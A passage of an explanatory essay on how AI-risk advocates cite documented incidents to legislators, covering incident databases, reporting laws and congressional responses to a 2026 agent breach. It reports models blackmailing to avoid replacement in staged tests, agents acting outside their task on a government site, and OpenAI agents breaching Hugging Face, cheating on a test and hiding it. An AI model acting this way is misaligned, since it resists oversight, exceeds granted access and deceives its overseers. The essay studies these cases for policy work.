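# Using Documented Incidents to Argue for AI Risk Policy

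## Why are advocates told to argue from real incidents?

People who want laws on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often argue from documented incidents, meaning events with a date and named parties in which an AI system did harm or came close to it. The risks range from fraud and personal injury, which courts and police already handle, to loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Nobody has yet documented a large-scale loss of control, so an advocate who warns of one is making a prediction, usually to a busy legislator who knows little about the subject. The common advice is to start with something that has already happened.

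Advocates are told to argue from real incidents mostly because of how a legislator's office works. ControlAI is a campaign group that briefs British parliamentarians on AI. Its policy advisor Leticia García Martínez, posting as leticiagarcia (2025), explains in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that when a visitor opens with the bare claim that AI could cause human extinction, the parliamentarian asks "How so?" The visitor then has to prove the claim, but is a stranger without the standing to be taken at their word. An event on the public record leaves the visitor with less to prove, because the legislator can look it up and a staff member can read the court file or call the company.

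Legislators also have little time. Members of the House of Commons typically have three to five staff, many of whom deal mainly with constituents' problems, and some members of the House of Lords have no staff at all. About 80 to 85% of the parliamentarians whom García Martínez met were only somewhat familiar with AI. In the United States, Kiri Wagstaff, a computer scientist who advised Senator Mark Kelly on AI, recommends a one-page brief, ideally delivered in person (Wagstaff (2025), in *What I Learned as an AI Advisor in the U.S. Congress*). One page is enough to describe an incident but usually too short to explain a theory of how advanced AI might fail.

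The legislator then has to repeat the case to colleagues, constituents and reporters. A persuasive argument is of little use if nobody can recall it a week later, and García Martínez found that legislators are reluctant to speak on a subject they cannot explain in their own words. A story about a named person or company is easier to retell, but the legislator who retells it also has to defend it, and has to correct the record if it turns out to be exaggerated.

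An incident can also show what a bill is for. Wagstaff worked on a proposal for a national campaign to teach consumers what AI can and cannot do. Wagstaff illustrates the need for it with lawyers who relied on court cases that an AI tool had invented. The example fits the proposal closely because the lawyers had not believed that the software could make things up. Senators Kelly and Mike Rounds introduced the bill in July 2024. An unfunded successor from May 2025 was still in committee when Wagstaff spoke that July.

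### The Center for AI Safety's three examples

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, gives this advice most plainly in *How to discuss AI Risks*, a guide written for general conversation rather than lobbying. Under the heading "Stay grounded", the guide tells readers to avoid hyperbole and "point to real incidents". It suggests deepfake frauds that have tricked executives, AIs blackmailing humans despite safety training, and ChatGPT encouraging a teenager to commit suicide. The guide says it is a small step from these incidents to the higher stakes of future systems. Critics dispute that step, arguing that the harms recorded so far are unrepresentative of what more advanced AI might do.

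The guide gives no source for any of its examples, and it lists a reported crime, a laboratory experiment and an allegation in a lawsuit as if they were the same sort of thing. The difference matters to someone who will repeat them in a hearing.

The best-known case of deepfake fraud, in which criminals use AI to fake a person's face or voice, is that of Arup, a British engineering firm. In early 2024 an employee in its Hong Kong office joined a video call with what looked like senior colleagues, all of them fakes, and transferred about 25 million US dollars to the fraudsters. Hong Kong police made the case public, and Arup later confirmed that it was the victim. The criminals impersonated executives to trick an employee, but the guide says the executives were tricked, a mistake that a sceptical member of a legislator's staff will notice. A legislator can say without qualification that criminals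 used AI to steal the money. It would be wrong to present the case as a system escaping human control, since the software did what the thieves wanted.

The blackmail example comes from experiments. In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, placed its own and other developers' models in an invented company, where each model learned that an executive planned to replace it and discovered an embarrassing secret about him. Many of the models threatened to reveal the secret. The researchers had built the scenario so that the model had few other ways to avoid replacement, and Anthropic said at the time that it had not seen such behaviour in real use. A legislator can therefore say that leading models, after safety training, chose blackmail in a test, but these experiments do not support the claim that AIs are blackmailing people.

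The third example matches a lawsuit that Matthew and Maria Raine filed against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. The parents allege that the chatbot validated, encouraged and assisted his plans, according to their lawyers' announcement, Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI responded in a court filing that November. The company called the death a tragedy but argued that the full chat history showed ChatGPT had not caused it. It also said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times.

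On 3 February 2026 a judge joined the case with eleven other suits as San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), and paused all twelve until a trial judge took charge. OpenAI had supported the move and Matthew Raine had opposed it. In August Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By 1 December the group had grown to 33 suits, according to a local news report, Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a service, as OpenAI argues, the stricter standards of product liability law would not apply.

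A legislator can say that a family has sued OpenAI and describe what the family alleges, along with the company's denial. Saying "ChatGPT killed a teenager" goes beyond what the sources above establish. Both sides rely on logs that show what the chatbot wrote, but the logs alone may not show whether those words caused the death.

### Terms

Several terms for these events have settled meanings. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, defines "AI incident" and "AI hazard". The term "control incident" comes from US federal guidance of October 2026. The hospital and driverless car examples below are invented.

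| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI incident | An event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm | The Arup fraud |
| AI hazard | An event in which an AI system could plausibly have led to such harm but did not | A hospital finds dangerous errors in its new dosing software before using it on patients |
| Near-miss | An event that fell short of an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one | A driverless car runs a red light and a pedestrian jumps clear |
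| Control incident | An event in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise limits set by its operator | The 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by an OpenAI agent |
| Staged test | An experiment in which researchers build a situation to see how a model behaves, with no outside party harmed | The blackmail experiments |

The terms overlap. A near-miss is usually also a hazard, but a hazard need not have come close to hurting anyone. In a control incident, the agent broke its operator's limits, whether or not harm followed. If harm did follow, it is also an AI incident. The Raine case is harder to classify because it is an AI incident only if the use of ChatGPT led to the death, and OpenAI disputes that it did. Public catalogues such as the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) have to classify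 cases like this long before a court rules on them.

### Leading with experts instead

ControlAI's briefers first answer "How so?" with a 2023 statement rather than with incidents. In it, Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The briefers hand over the list of signatories and explain who some of them are, so that the claim doesn't come only from a stranger. The Center for AI Safety published the statement, so the two approaches have more in common than their openings suggest.

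When advocates cite authorities, some parliamentarians reply that company heads talk up the danger to attract investment. García Martínez considers this a fair concern and answers it by pointing to people with less to gain, such as Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak about the risks, and employees who were willing to give up valuable shares to speak publicly.

Examples come later, as support, particularly when the conversation turns to loss of control. Many legislators have only seen AI do small things badly. One staffer told García Martínez that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". García Martínez writes that concrete examples of worrying behaviour help bridge the gap between that experience and the warnings, "even if only partially". The research paper that the post recommends for this purpose reports staged tests in which Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, looked for scheming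 by leading models. The post also lists a newspaper article on the subject, headlined "'Scheming' ChatGPT tried to stop itself from being shut down". A legislator who reads only the headline could easily think this happened in ordinary use rather than in an experiment.

By mid-May 2025, García Martínez had briefed over 70 parliamentarians for the campaign, and one in three of them had backed a statement that names extinction as a risk and calls for regulation of the most powerful systems. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez reports 140 introductory briefings and over 100 supporters by February 2026. Staffers and members of Parliament had wrongly warned at the outset that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

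ControlAI's results are not enough to show that expert warnings work better than incidents. ControlAI had no comparison group, since it did not brief a similar set of offices with a pitch built on incidents and count how many signed. The parliamentarians it met had also agreed to a meeting, which makes them more receptive than Parliament as a whole. A signature is a public commitment, but a much smaller one than a vote on a bill that imposes costs.

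Dividing 100 by 140 also does not give a success rate, because fourteen of the briefings reached only staff, and some people became involved without ever being contacted by ControlAI. As the campaign grew, supporters introduced colleagues and constituents wrote to their members. García Martínez credits outside causes as well, including the pace of AI development and harms that had become hard to ignore, such as the mass production of sexualised deepfakes. Incidents may therefore have helped a campaign that did not lead with them.

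In practice, advocates often combine the two. *Congressional Briefing Printouts* (Torres, 2026) includes a downloadable four-page handout for congressional offices that covers both the experts raising the alarm and documented incidents of misaligned behaviour, in which a system acts against its developers' intentions.

### Choosing incidents to fit a policy

A strategy argument that circulated on AI safety forums in 2026 goes much further than this advice. Its premise is that more incidents are probably coming, and its conclusion is that advocates should amplify the ones that make their preferred policy look urgent, choosing them with a non-technical sceptic who cares about national security in mind. The reasoning is that governments accept costly rules once people have felt the damage. Tighter drug laws followed thalidomide, a medicine that caused severe birth defects, and a fire on a polluted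 American river helped to bring about stronger water protection. Mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders has had wide support for years, but there has been no disaster to prompt action, and the bill has sat in committee. The argument's explanation for one awkward case, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, is mainly that industry found cheap substitutes.

This argument has some merit. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, likewise observe that the Chernobyl disaster and the 2008 financial crisis made governments act on risks that experts had long understood. But they add that crises "have not reliably produced good governance". For example, the thalidomide scandal was about safety, yet the resulting rules also required proof that drugs work. The forum argument itself includes the concession that these rules slow drug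 development far more than was necessary to prevent a repeat.

It is normal for advocates to choose an incident because it exposes a gap that a bill would close, as Wagstaff's lawyers did. This becomes a problem when legislators hear only about the incidents that fit the policy. Such a collection cannot show how common these events are or whether they are becoming more frequent, though a busy reader will probably assume that it does. Opponents can also assemble a collection of cases in which existing law worked well.

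Vividness can also lead an advocate to choose the wrong case. Someone who wants licences for the developers of the most powerful models might open with Arup because everyone understands a theft, but a staff member could ask whether a licence would have stopped it, and the answer is far from obvious. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested* argues that when advocates link safety policies to other political aims, the overlap has to be genuine, and that they should not "shoehorn in" those policies under false pretences. The same applies to choosing incidents. ControlAI's experience suggests a practical reason for this restraint. Much of its later support came through members who vouched for the campaign to their colleagues, and a member who has repeated a one-sided example in public has little reason to vouch for it again.

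## What do the incident databases record, and how should they be cited?

Advocates can usually find the cases and numbers they need in one of two public catalogues. People find and edit the entries in the AI Incident Database (AIID), while the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) is almost fully automated. Both rely mainly on news reports, so they mostly record harms that journalists noticed and reported.

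### The AI Incident Database

Sean McGregor, a research engineer, began work on the AIID in late 2018. He modeled it on aviation, which became safe because the industry studied and archived its accidents. McGregor explains in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that AI companies had no shared record and kept repeating the same mistakes. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit he helped found, now runs the database.

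Volunteers send the AIID reports, mostly news articles but also court filings, academic papers and social media posts. By mid-2026 it had received 5,866 submissions and listed 1,460 incidents (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*). Of those submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, most of whom forward articles when they come across them. The database's contents therefore depend a good deal on what a small group of people happens to read.

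Editors then decide which reports count as incidents. Under the AI Incident Database's guide, they check whether a report describes a specific event and whether the harm would have happened without the AI. They are also supposed to avoid entering a later article or lawsuit as a new event. But the editors work from published accounts, and the database's definition of an incident covers "alleged" harm and near harm, so a disputed case such as the Raine family's lawsuit can qualify. An entry therefore does not prove that the AI was at fault, and the total of 1,460 is not a count of actual harms.

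McGregor expected companies and governments to build and share their own incident collections, but this has mostly not happened. He attributes the companies' silence to liability law, because a court can order a company to hand over a candid account of what went wrong, and that account would help a plaintiff. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar suits awaiting the result. Governments already collect data on software security flaws, which most people think benefits both businesses and the public. A government register of harms would face much more political opposition because it would expose powerful companies to more lawsuits. McGregor advises governments to start with AI security incidents and then expand to other kinds.

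This is McGregor's view after eight years of asking for the data, and McGregor offers no survey of company lawyers to support it. There is better evidence that companies stay silent. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka et al., 2026) matched 1,901 incidents to companies' filings with the US securities regulator and found that the companies themselves had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Those filings are meant for investors, so leaving an incident out is not necessarily concealment.

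### The OECD's monitor

In AIM, language models do most of the work that the AIID gives to editors. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a process that has run since November 2024 and now runs daily:

1. Event Registry, a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day, groups articles about the same happening into an "event". AIM retrieves the events with AI-related tags, such as facial recognition or self-driving cars.
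2. A small language model discards events that look irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, working from a summary of each event.
3. The models classify each article separately, this time from its text. If the articles point to a different label from the summary, the event takes the most common label among them.
4. Another model writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the country, the type of harm and its severity. It uses three articles from different outlets, chosen by the outlets' rank in their country.
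5. The system finds the ten existing entries most similar to the new one, and a model judges whether any of them describe the same event.

The article-by-article check can correct a misleading summary but not errors in the articles themselves. The OECD warns that it "does not independently verify" what the news outlets report, so if three newspapers make the same mistake, AIM will repeat it.

AIM also tends to count long-running stories more than once, because it adds articles to an event for only four days and later coverage is likely to become a separate entry. A death that leads to a lawsuit and then a trial may be in the news for years. Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM for American cases involving chatbots and self-harm and found 77 matching entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, three individual cases were left, so an advocate who told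 a committee about "77 cases" would be overstating the count.

The OECD says in one place that AIM adds about 10 incidents and hazards a day and in another that it adds about 30, without explaining the difference. A count taken directly from AIM is safer to cite, along with the search date and filters.

The choice of database matters even more. By mid-2026 AIM listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, about ten times the AIID's total. The gap can be wider on a single subject. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children, 1,143 from AIM and 47 from the AIID. The collection excludes duplicates, so part of the gap may come from which database was credited for events listed in both.

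### Rising counts

Both catalogues are growing quickly. *Turning AI Harms into Operational Risk* (2026), a white paper from the software vendor RadarFirst, cites Stanford University's AI Index, which counted 362 AIID incidents in 2025, up 55% from 2024. An advocate should cite the Index itself, since RadarFirst sells risk management and has an interest in the number. RadarFirst presents the figure under the heading "AI incidents are on the rise", but it counts only recorded incidents, which can increase because reporters have become more interested in AI.

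AIM's monthly counts have also risen, but the OECD changed its method in November 2024 and is still reclassifying older entries with the new one. Differences between counts from before and after that date may therefore partly reflect the change in method.

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (February 2026) takes a more careful approach, sorting AIM's reports into 14 themes, including child safety, cyberattacks and privacy, and tracking each theme's share of the coverage. Some shares are rising, some fluctuate, and others are falling. A falling share does not mean fewer events. In a hypothetical case, a theme that drops from 20% of 100 reports to 10% of 300 has grown from 20 reports to 30.

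### Six filters

Mengesha and colleagues, who include McGregor, describe six filters that an event must pass before it appears in a public database. Somebody has to be able to notice the harm (detection) and recognise that an AI system caused it (attribution). A record has to exist and survive (recording), then reach someone who will report it (disclosure). The database has to pick up the report (capture), and the event has to fit the database's definition of an incident (scope). Harm from one of their examples, a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes, could be filtered out at almost any of these points, particularly in a country where few journalists write in English. A shocking chatbot reply that an American user posts online will probably pass all six.

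Small losses at each filter add up because they multiply:

recorded events = actual events × the pass rates of all six filters

Suppose that 1,000 events of one kind occur and that 90% of them pass each of the six filters. (The rates in this example are invented, and real ones would differ from filter to filter.) The database will record 1,000 × 0.9⁶, or about 531. If 1,000 events of a second kind occur and only 50% pass each filter, it will record 1,000 × 0.5⁶, or about 16. Someone comparing the two totals would conclude that the first kind of harm is 34 times as common, although both happened equally often. If better reporting raised each pass rate for the second kind from 50% to 60%, its count would roughly triple to 47 with no change in the number of events.

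This distortion is called reporting bias, and it limits what a count can prove. A well-sourced entry can show that a kind of event has happened and how it unfolded. A total can serve as a rough minimum for the harm done. Mengesha and colleagues think this holds for most kinds of harm, even in a database that counts some events twice, because so much goes unreported. A total of zero proves very little, and *Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026) warns users of the AIID that "absence of a matching incident is not evidence of absence of risk".

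Incident counts are weakest as evidence that AI is becoming more dangerous, because they also rise when more people use it. Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate the two effects for chatbots. They estimated how many times Americans had conversations seeking a chatbot's support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and in how many of those conversations the chatbot encouraged the idea or failed to discourage it. The bad responses rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, but the conversations tripled from 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from about 60% to 33%.

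The estimates are rough because they rest largely on figures from OpenAI, which the researchers extended to other companies' chatbots. The researchers' model also gave only a 59% chance that use had grown while harm per conversation had not. If the estimates are right, a legislator could truthfully say either that chatbots were failing more people or that they were getting safer to use, but a count of incidents would have supported only the first statement.

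### Official reports

News-based databases are particularly poor at recording control incidents, in which an AI agent breaks its operator's limits. These can happen entirely inside a company, with no victim to alert a reporter, so the public learns of them only if the company or a regulator discloses them. Several governments have begun to ask companies for reports. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) sets out the deadlines in the Californian and European laws, and *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes the second of the bills below.

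| Measure | Deadline for companies | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Law since 2024, with start dates that vary by type of system |
| US federal guidance | None | Voluntary, published October 2026 |
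| H.R. 9333 | None known | House bill, introduced June 2026 |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | 7 days after discovery | House bill, introduced 25 June 2026 |

The Californian law applies to developers of the most advanced models and covers a short list of "critical safety incidents". Three of the four kinds involve actual harm, such as a death or injury caused by loss of control of a model. In the fourth, a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe and outside a test designed to provoke such deception. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same definition.

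The European duty in the table applies to "high-risk" systems, such as some used in hiring or credit, and a separate article covers the most powerful general-purpose models. Most high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone many of them. A speaker should therefore check when the duty applies to a system before saying that a company broke it.

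These laws may help regulators more than advocates. Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither the European nor the Californian law requires companies to publish their reports. A legislator may have to ask the authority for a briefing.

The federal guidance goes further but is not binding. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the federal standards, signals intelligence and cybersecurity agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA), sets out ten practices for companies that train or test advanced agents, including preserving evidence, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. It covers near-misses as well as control incidents. According to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026), a White House task force had said earlier that month that developers "must immediately disclose" incidents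 involving their models, and then put a defence official in charge of designing a process. While most reporting remains voluntary, a company may have the most published incidents only because it is the most candid.

The two House bills would give federal incident reporting a basis in law. H.R. 9333 would define terms for incidents and establish a path to federal reporting that starts with voluntary measures, according to McGregor. The AI Incident Reporting Act, from the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, would make reporting compulsory for models that the Commerce Department selects. The department would have to pass the most serious cases to congressional leaders within 48 hours. A bill imposes no duties until it becomes law, and either of these will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027.

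### Citing a case: the visa applications

A database is a good place to find a case, but a legislator should cite the original document wherever there is one. In October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes several occasions on which its Claude models did things that nobody had asked for. The best known involves applications for American visas. A legislator could put it like this:

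In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted a real government form when it should have used a practice copy. According to press accounts, the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August. None had been processed when the problem was discovered, and the department says its systems were never compromised.

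The primary source is Anthropic's report, but it does not name the organisations involved, partly at their request. Anyone who names the State Department therefore needs a second source. Hoefer gives the department's response and the total of 20, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives the split between the months. A careful staff member would also ask the department to confirm these details.

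The known harm is slight. Anthropic, judging its own product, says the cases it has identified had "minimal real-world impact", and the department's statement is consistent with that. Without evidence of actual harm, the episode does not clearly meet the OECD's definition of an AI incident. Hoefer thinks it looks much like a control incident, since the model left its assigned task without being told to. The episode was more than a staged test, because the forms reached a real government office.

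The case supports the modest claim that a leading company's model, during testing, repeatedly acted outside its task on a live government website. It also supports an argument for broader reporting rules. Nobody died or was hurt, and the published accounts do not describe the model deceiving Anthropic, so the episode would probably fall outside California's list of critical safety incidents. Congress might well want to hear of such cases without relying on companies to volunteer them.

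The incident does not support the claim that an AI hacked the State Department or obtained a visa. It is also not an example of loss of control, since nothing in these accounts suggests that Anthropic was unable to stop or correct the model. Twenty applications are weak evidence of how often models do this unless one also knows how many times Anthropic ran the test, and they provide no basis for comparing Anthropic with companies that have published less.

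Anthropic's other disclosures from that October need separate citations because they support different claims. One model sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay, which makes this the better case for a reporting deadline. In Georgia, state officials said that Claude had used the state's public data hub and had not entered the voter registration system, so by their account it would be inaccurate to call the incident a break-in (Compton, *Claude AI accessed publicly available Georgia voter data, Anthropic confirms*, 2026).

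## Do incidents change what legislators do?

Serious incidents get legislators' attention, but that attention seldom leads to a law on its own. The best recent example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents breached the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Over the next four months, members of Congress cited the breach in support of several bills, a Senate investigation, a hearing and a new House caucus. By the start of December, Congress had apparently not passed an AI safety law.

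### The Hugging Face breach

In July, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test of its AI agents, and some of them entered Hugging Face's systems without permission. Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later described the scale to a Senate subcommittee. According to his testimony, reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026), OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents, some 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the breach. The agents also cheated on the test and spent days trying to hide it. Painter called the breach "just an offshoot" of that larger effort.

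OpenAI disclosed the breach the same month and published an internal investigation in late August. Two outside safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated, but *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (Solender and Curi, 2026) describes their work as incomplete and limited in scope. The figures are therefore best credited to Painter's testimony. OpenAI accepts that the incident was serious but is contesting a lawsuit over it.

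### What Congress did

The first bill after the OpenAI breach came on 23 July. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican behind June's incident-reporting bill, proposed letting the Department of Homeland Security order leading companies to slow or shut down models it considers too dangerous. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) presents the bill as a response to the breach.

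A milder bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, followed on 3 September from Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. It would give NIST, the federal standards agency, a year to write security standards for organisations that use AI agents. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, though the bill would push federal contractors to meet them, according to *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026). They are meant to help organisations keep track of the agents on their own networks, so it isn't obvious that they would have prevented a breach that began in a developer's test.

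On 10 September Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation. In a letter to OpenAI, he called its handling of the test "reckless", objected that its report had left out important details, and asked 16 questions. The same day Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, cited the breach when he asked OpenAI to let federal cybersecurity agencies assess its models, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

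Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI" on 30 September. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear. The breach was the central example, but speakers also cited other events and wanted different things.

| Speaker | Events the speaker drew on | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Josh Hawley, chair | The growing number of AI-related cyber incidents | Make developers pay for damage their systems cause |
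| Paul Ohm, law professor at Georgetown University | The breach, and the difficulty of proving intent when an agent acts alone | Clearer federal law, with strict liability (no need to prove intent or carelessness) if agents cause injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure |
| Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research | Recent agent incidents, which he called "our warning shots" | Independent evaluations during development, stronger monitoring, and models whose reasoning people can still inspect |
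| Kurt Gaudette, of the industrial security firm Dragos | A failed AI-assisted attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico | Better sharing of information about attacks and a clear federal contact for utilities |

Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that nobody knows how many such incidents occur, because companies may never report many of them. The breach gave all these speakers a reason to act but did not help them choose between policies such as Hawley's rule, which would apply after the damage, and Hobbhahn's evaluations, which are meant to prevent it.

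Senators also disagreed about China. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place", since American companies could fall behind if they slowed down and China did not. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, wanted stronger safeguards but no pause, because China would not pause either. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that a government that restricts the internet so severely would let rogue agents loose in its own economy. The split did not follow party lines. The breach could not settle the disagreement, since an accident at an American company does not show what Chinese regulators will do.

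In November, three House members launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to propose bills and brief colleagues after major incidents. Seven of its 26 members are Republicans. *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the caucus's founders cited the breach and a similar incident at Anthropic.

### Cause or coincidence?

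Some of this would probably have happened anyway, because Congress was already working on AI. On 4 June, House members from both parties proposed a framework that would override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). Three weeks later, the House Science Committee approved a bill to write the federal AI standards office into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

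The FRONTIER Act is a bipartisan House bill that would require audits and transparency reports from the most advanced developers. Its text came from an earlier and broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The bill looks like another reaction to the breach because it became public on 23 July, the same day as the "kill switch" bill. Counting every bill introduced after the breach would therefore overstate how many the breach prompted.

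Hawley's investigation depended on the breach, but warnings from researchers also affected its timing and probably made the matter more urgent. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Hawley wrote to OpenAI two days later, citing three Anthropic researchers who had said that week that AI had a greater than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade. ABC News reported that lawmakers also seemed to be responding to the resignation. A resignation is a warning rather than an incident, so September's activity is partly evidence for leading with experts, as ControlAI does.

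The November election is another possible cause, at least of the caucus. *US Midterms Results Present 'Real Moment for Change'* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. The poll does not show how many of them were thinking of rogue agents. Another exit poll found that large majorities opposed building a data centre in their own community.

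There is much less evidence that the breach changed any law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. That week, the House passed a bill on what data centres should pay for electricity. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Senate Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. The Senate's usual fast track requires unanimous consent, so a single objection can stop a bill that most senators support.

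The White House preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September President Trump signed an accord with OpenAI and other leading companies that promised internal controls and independent auditors. Earlier that month he had dismissed AI safety warnings as a "hoax". *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent security incidents. The incidents therefore had effects outside Congress, though the voluntary accord may have made a law seem less urgent.

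The prospects for 2027 are unclear. Democrats will control both chambers from January, when all unpassed bills lapse. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely Speaker, declined in October to rule out a special House panel on AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) notes that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against such a panel to protect their own committees' powers.

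### Why many disasters produce no law

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible event that moves a problem up the political agenda. John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the classic account of how this works, argues that change becomes likely when three things coincide: people recognise a problem, somebody has a workable proposal ready, and the politics are favourable. A disaster mainly helps people recognise the problem. Kingdon thought that one event rarely does even this alone, and that an event has more effect when it confirms an existing worry or when similar events follow. The Hugging Face breach confirmed an existing worry, and AI companies disclosed several more incidents that autumn.

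A disaster's effect on policy also depends on whether people use it to argue for change. Thomas Birkland compared several types of disaster in *After Disaster* (1997) and found that earthquakes led to more policy debate than hurricanes did. Scientists and engineers had organised to press for earthquake preparedness, but no comparable group did so for hurricanes. AI safety now has such a group, as the witness list on 30 September showed.

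The wreck of the oil tanker Exxon Valdez in Alaska helped produce a law. Congress had argued about oil spill liability for more than a decade, partly over whether a federal law should override stricter state laws. The tanker ran aground in March 1989, and the Oil Pollution Act, which left the states' powers intact, became law seventeen months later, in August 1990. Given that delay, it is too early to say that the Hugging Face breach has failed to produce a law.

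The debate on AI now includes the same dispute over state laws. The June framework would override them for three years. A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in October would override some of them, including California's SB 53. Safety advocates criticised the draft as weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

Other disasters led to little federal legislation, or none for years. In 2017 hackers stole the personal data of about 147 million Americans from Equifax, a credit reporting company. Congress held hearings and considered many bills, but the main result was a narrow measure in 2018 that let people freeze their credit files for free. After a gunman murdered 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012, 54 of 100 senators voted to expand background checks on gun buyers. The proposal failed because it needed 60 votes.

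An agency can act faster when it already has the legal power. On 29 October 2026 The New York Times published the first report in a scandal over the chipmaker Nvidia's links to China. By 16 November the Commerce Department had issued an interim rule on advanced AI chips. An advocate who wants a quick response to an incident may therefore do better to look for a power an agency already has than to ask for a new law.

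Lists of disasters that changed the law, such as thalidomide and the Cuyahoga River fire, leave out cases like the Equifax data breach. A fairer test would start with every serious disaster of a given type and count how many led to legislation.

### Do stories move legislators more than statistics?

Randomised experiments can separate the effect of a message from other influences, which neither the events of 2026 nor ControlAI's briefings can do. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes one such experiment about AI. Schiff and Schiff worked with a think tank to email about 7,300 US state legislators in late 2021. Some received a story, such as that of Robert Williams, who was mistakenly arrested because of facial recognition. Others received expert information with fact sheets, and a control group received only basic information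 about the think tank.

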